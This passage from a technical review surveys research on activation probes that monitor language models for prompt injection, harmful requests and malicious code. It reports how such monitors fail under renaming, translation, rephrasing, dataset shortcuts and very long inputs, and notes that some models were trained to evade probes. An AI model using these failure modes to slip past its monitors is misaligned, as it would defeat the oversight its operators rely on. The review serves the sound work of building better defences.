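Some developers monitor their own closed models. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Anthropic uses probes in many of its products to check the results that tools return to the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, partly because of their low cost. Customers who rely on such a monitor can't measure its recall or false positive rate on the underlying activations, so they have to trust the developer's account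 of how well it works.

A malicious user's choice of model determines whether a provider can probe it. The attackers in the logs that Cisco Talos collected used commercial coding agents, and PROMPTFLUX sent its requests to Google's Gemini, so the providers could have run probes. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately controls the activations and has no reason to monitor them. Defenders then have only the finished code, so they have to run any probe on a model that reviews it.

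## How probes behave when code or prompts change form

There are no tests of probes on deliberately obfuscated code, so the closest evidence of how disguise affects a probe comes from two lines of research. One measures how much a model's activations change when researchers change the names in a program or translate it. The other takes probes that detect harmful requests and tests them on requests that look different from their training data.

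### Activations before and after a rewrite

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced every programmer-chosen name with a short random string and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. They ran both versions through two open models, averaged the activations over all tokens, and compared the averages at each layer using cosine similarity. They then made the same comparison between programs that solve the same problem in two languages.

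In both tests, similarity was at or near its highest in the middle layers (8 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). The same layers held the least information about grammar. A linear probe that predicted each token's grammatical role was least accurate at layer 9 of the Llama model and layer 36 of the Qwen model. Yin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers mostly represent what an algorithm does. *TokDrift* (2025) found a similar pattern for small rewrites that change how the code is split into tokens. Similarity was high in the middle layers and dropped at the last.

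The models still represent which programming language the code is in. When Yin and colleagues switched off 315 neurons associated with Go in the Llama model, the share of Go problems it solved within three attempts fell from 35% to 4%, while the share for Python barely changed. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identified language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages.

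High similarity between two programs' activations means little unless unrelated programs score lower. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) therefore compares programs that solve the same problem with randomly mismatched ones. It also found that activations for code in high-level languages are closer to those for English descriptions of the problem than activations for code in systems languages are. Some translations may therefore change activations more than others.

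Even when the activations for two versions of a program are really similar, a probe that works on one may fail on the other. In the first section's invented example, the rewrite that scored below the alarm threshold has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the original. The similarity may also reflect a property other than the one the probe is meant to detect. Melo and colleagues found it far easier to read the type of weakness from activations than to tell whether the code was vulnerable at all. A middle layer could represent a sorting function almost identically in Python and Java and still be a poor place to look for a planted flaw.

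### Probes tested after renaming

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested probes on renamed code. The probes detect a variable's role, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value found so far. In the `average` function from the first section, `total` has the adding role and keeps it when someone renames the variable `b`.

The researchers trained probes on five open models. For each of eleven roles, they took 100 pairs of variables, one with the role and one without, and gave both a neutral name. They left the probes unchanged and compared them with two classifiers that used no activations.

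| Classifier | Change in AUC | AUC after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | −0.006 to −0.017 | 0.878 to 0.887 |
| Classifier using the text of the code | −0.017 | 0.723 |
| Classifier using only the variable's name | −0.110 | 0.492 |

Renaming lowered the probes' AUC only slightly, and they remained well ahead of the text classifier. But at a fixed threshold, it reversed the verdict on 10.8% of the variables that had the role and 12.4% of those that didn't. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, fell only from 0.830 to 0.809 because many of these changes cancelled out. By these figures, roughly 7% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

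The renaming was also mild. Vasson and colleagues changed one variable at a time and left all other names and comments in place, whereas an obfuscation tool usually replaces every name it can.

In a second test, they kept the variable's name but edited the code so that the variable no longer had its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, but still flagged 68% to 71% of the edited versions. They evidently responded both to the variable's behaviour and to surroundings that the edit left unchanged. Melo and colleagues also found that probes were better at ranking two versions than at judging one alone.

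The token used for the probe mattered more than renaming did. A model processes code from left to right, so at the first `total` in `total = total + price` it has not yet reached the expression that gives the variable its role. Probes trained at that token ranked 50% to 59% of the edited pairs correctly in most models, little better than chance. Probes trained at the end of the statement ranked 79% to 92% correctly.

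### Probes tested in another language

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) trained probes to predict data types, such as whole number, text or list, in one programming language and tested them on another. They generated 90,000 programs in both Java and Python, with different random names in each language, and used two models from 2023, CodeLlama and SantaCoder. One set of probes predicted the type of a function's input, and another predicted the type of its output.

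The table gives each probe's accuracy minus that of an identical probe trained on random labels, in percentage points. A score of zero means the probe did no better than the one trained on random labels.

| Model and property | Trained and tested on Java | Trained on Java, tested on Python | Trained and tested on Python | Trained on Python, tested on Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, input type | 87 | 73 | 84 | 47 |
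| SantaCoder, input type | 87 | 64 | 85 | 73 |
| CodeLlama, result type | 91 | 4 | 44 | 45 |
| SantaCoder, result type | 83 | 15 | 40 | 53 |

The probes for input types transferred fairly well. For result types, the Java probes nearly failed on Python, although the Python probes could find some of the information in the Python activations. This is probably because Java requires programmers to write the type beside each variable and Python doesn't. A Java probe can learn to respond to the written type, which ordinary Python lacks. When Gorgone and Carcassi added written types to the Python programs, the Java probes' scores rose from 4 to 45 for CodeLlama and from 15 to 70 for SantaCoder.

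The written type was thus a shortcut feature. It was always correct in Java, so training never penalized the probe for relying on it. The Python probes had to use other evidence, and they did at least as well on Java as on Python for result types.

Probes also scored lower within a single language when the researchers gave variables names that suggested the wrong type. The Python probes' scores for input types fell from 84 to 61 on CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 on SantaCoder.

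A probe that transfers to a new language may not transfer to a new type of weakness, and vice versa. Wiryadi's Python probes still worked to some extent on unfamiliar types of weakness.

### When translation shifts every score

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, offer an account of what translation does inside a model that writes code. They propose that the model's internal state is roughly a sum of separate parts:

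$$h \approx h_0 + F(\text{function}) + L(\text{language}) + S(\text{strategy}).$$

Here, a program's function is what it computes, and its strategy is how it does so, for example with a loop or with recursion.

To test whether a model represents a program's function separately from its programming language, researchers let the model process a task description and then blocked its access to the description, so that it had to write the program from its stored internal state. They edited that state before the model wrote anything. To change one function into another, they used the difference between the two functions' states, averaged over other programming languages. If function and language are represented separately, the same edit should work in a language not used to compute it.

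Edits from other languages usually worked almost as well as edits from the target language. The researchers could also start from a prompt that specified neither function nor language, add one edit for each, and get a working program. Changing all three parts at once was much harder. None of this worked on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

For a linear probe, the formula has a simple consequence. Translating a program changes only the language part, so the weighted sum changes by

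$$w \cdot \big(L(\text{new}) - L(\text{old})\big),$$

which is the same amount for every program. As with the invented functions in the section on reviewing models, such a shift leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged but can move harmful code below the alarm threshold. A separate threshold for each language would fix this, and a team could set it using only harmless code in that language.

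The data-type experiment showed signs of such a shift, as CodeLlama's probes tended to predict "whole number" too often after a change of language. But a constant shift can't be the full explanation. In the tests by Vasson and colleagues, the AUC for one role was 0.97 in Python and 0.68 in JavaScript, even though the training data included both languages. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't close this gap. Christensen and colleagues also tested only four simple tasks, and they edited the stored values that a model reuses from earlier tokens, which are not quite the activations that most probes use.

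### Probes that learned the phrasing of harmful requests

Research on prompts tests probes that detect harm itself, though in English requests rather than code. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models, each time using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on new items from the same collections and on collections not used in training.

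| Test data | Correct verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the training collections | Both kinds | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly, unseen | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench, unseen | Harmful | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench, unseen | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |

The probes missed most of the unfamiliar harmful requests. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections, so a high score there doesn't require understanding harm.

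Next, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The requests were now harmless, but the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When the researchers rephrased these requests to remove the structure they shared with the harmful ones, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

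Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

The false alarms on the innocent requests are strong evidence for that conclusion. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence, because these probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, including the harmful ones in HarmBench. They might have classified the rephrased requests as harmless only because those were unfamiliar. The training data also made shortcuts easy to learn, because it included only one collection of each kind and at most 500 examples from each collection.

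Reading a different layer didn't solve the problem. On AdvBench, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of harmful requests. Probes on the middle layers did slightly better than those on the first, but the stability that Yin and colleagues found in the middle layers was not enough to make a probe reliable.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful. Their answers were correct 96.5% to 100% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar collections, so the models could make a distinction that the probes had missed.

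*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reduces probes' reliance on trigger words. Its probe monitors conversations about biology and chemistry, where experts and attackers use the same terms. In training, a conversation counts as harmful only if several stretches of text together support that verdict, so one alarming word has less influence. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes.

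### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much ordinary tests overstate a probe's accuracy. The study used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary emails. In the ordinary test, the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In the stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

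| Model | AUC, same datasets | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes look nearly perfect on the ordinary test, but their failures are unpredictable in ways that averages don't show. On one dataset of attacks against AI agents, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

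A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time using Llama's activations. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. This shortcut wasn't the only cause of the gap, which persisted on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One of them removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, apparently because those directions overlapped with the ones that carried information about harm.

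### How far the parallel with packers goes

Each of Fomin's datasets had only one label, so a probe could get the label right by recognising which dataset an example came from. Malware classifiers could use a similar shortcut when Aghakhani and colleagues used different packers for harmless and malicious programs, because recognising the packer was enough. Either shortcut scores well on an ordinary test, where sources and labels are paired as they were in training.

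In both studies, accuracy was also worse than guessing when the shortcut led to the wrong answer. It was below 13% when Aghakhani and colleagues swapped the packers, and between 8% and 37% on the innocent requests that Wang and colleagues wrote in the style of harmful ones.

Removing known shortcuts did not solve the problem in either malware detection or probing. After Mohammed and Zhang balanced their malware data for packing, their network relied on digital certificates instead. When Fomin disabled 14 shortcut features in a probe, its AUC barely changed because other features compensated for them.

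The parallel fails because a packer can hide a program's content from every static classifier, while a renamed function or a rephrased request still contains everything the model needs to work out its meaning. Better training can therefore help a probe in cases where it couldn't help a classifier of strongly encrypted files. For example, in a study by He and colleagues, probes built for ordinary models still detected harmful intent with an AUC of about 0.99 when applied to versions that had learned to use encoded text. Because those models had learned the encoding, they could read the text as someone with the key can read an encrypted file.

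The comparison between trigger words in a request and function names in a program is also only an analogy. The innocent requests kept their form and changed their meaning, whereas obfuscation changes a program's form and keeps its behaviour. So the requests are better evidence about false alarms on harmless code that resembles malware than about disguised malware that a probe would miss.

### Gemini and the problem of long inputs

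Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used what it learned to deploy probes in its Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in which every test set differed from the training data. The probes failed most on long inputs, where the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

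The table compares four probes with two Gemini models prompted for a verdict. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, does this within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
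|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Windowed probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

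A short calculation explains the first row. If $m$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens belong to the harmful request and score $s_1$ on average, while the rest score $s_0$, the overall average is

$$s_0 + \frac{m}{n}(s_1 - s_0).$$

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a 500-token request moves the average by less than a thousandth of the difference between $s_1$ and $s_0$.

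Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each stretch of harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a prompt with 900,000 stretches would trigger at least one about 59% of the time. A linear probe that used the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

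Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's problem with them but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts. Neither long-prompt training nor windowing helped much with conversations that become harmful over several turns. In those conversations, the windowed probe missed about twice as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

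Coding agents often work with large codebases, so input length matters even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Most vulnerability probes are validated on single functions and could fail on a whole project just because it is longer.

### Probes compared with text classifiers

In the Gemini tests, the prompted Flash model had a slightly lower weighted error than the best probes, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true order could be reversed. The comparison also depends on the weighting, which counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

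The researchers got the best results by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. A combination could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with two classifiers that process only text, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, and with the same Llama model asked for a verdict. The probe's results come from the strict test, which used a dataset the probe had never seen.

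| | Probe | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Llama asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 64.7% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other material caught | 53.1% | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.7% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

LlamaGuard was much better at recognising harmful requests, the task it was built for, and the probe was better at finding hidden instructions. PromptGuard 2 is hard to compare with the probe because it raised far fewer false alarms. The prompted model's results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across four versions, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, with false positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. Fomin compared the probe with the best usable version at the same false positive rate, 3.5%, and the probe caught 68% of hidden instructions while the prompted model caught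 46%.

These tests used fixed datasets, so they don't measure how well either method resists someone who adapts to it. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that activation-based monitors were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust to attacks, whatever access the attacker had. Later stress tests have defeated simple probes, in some cases by training models to evade them.

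The workshop paper also found that the probes' errors were uncorrelated with the text classifiers' errors. If a probe misses 30% of harmful items, a text classifier misses 20%, and their misses are independent, only 6% get past both, though using both also combines their false alarms.
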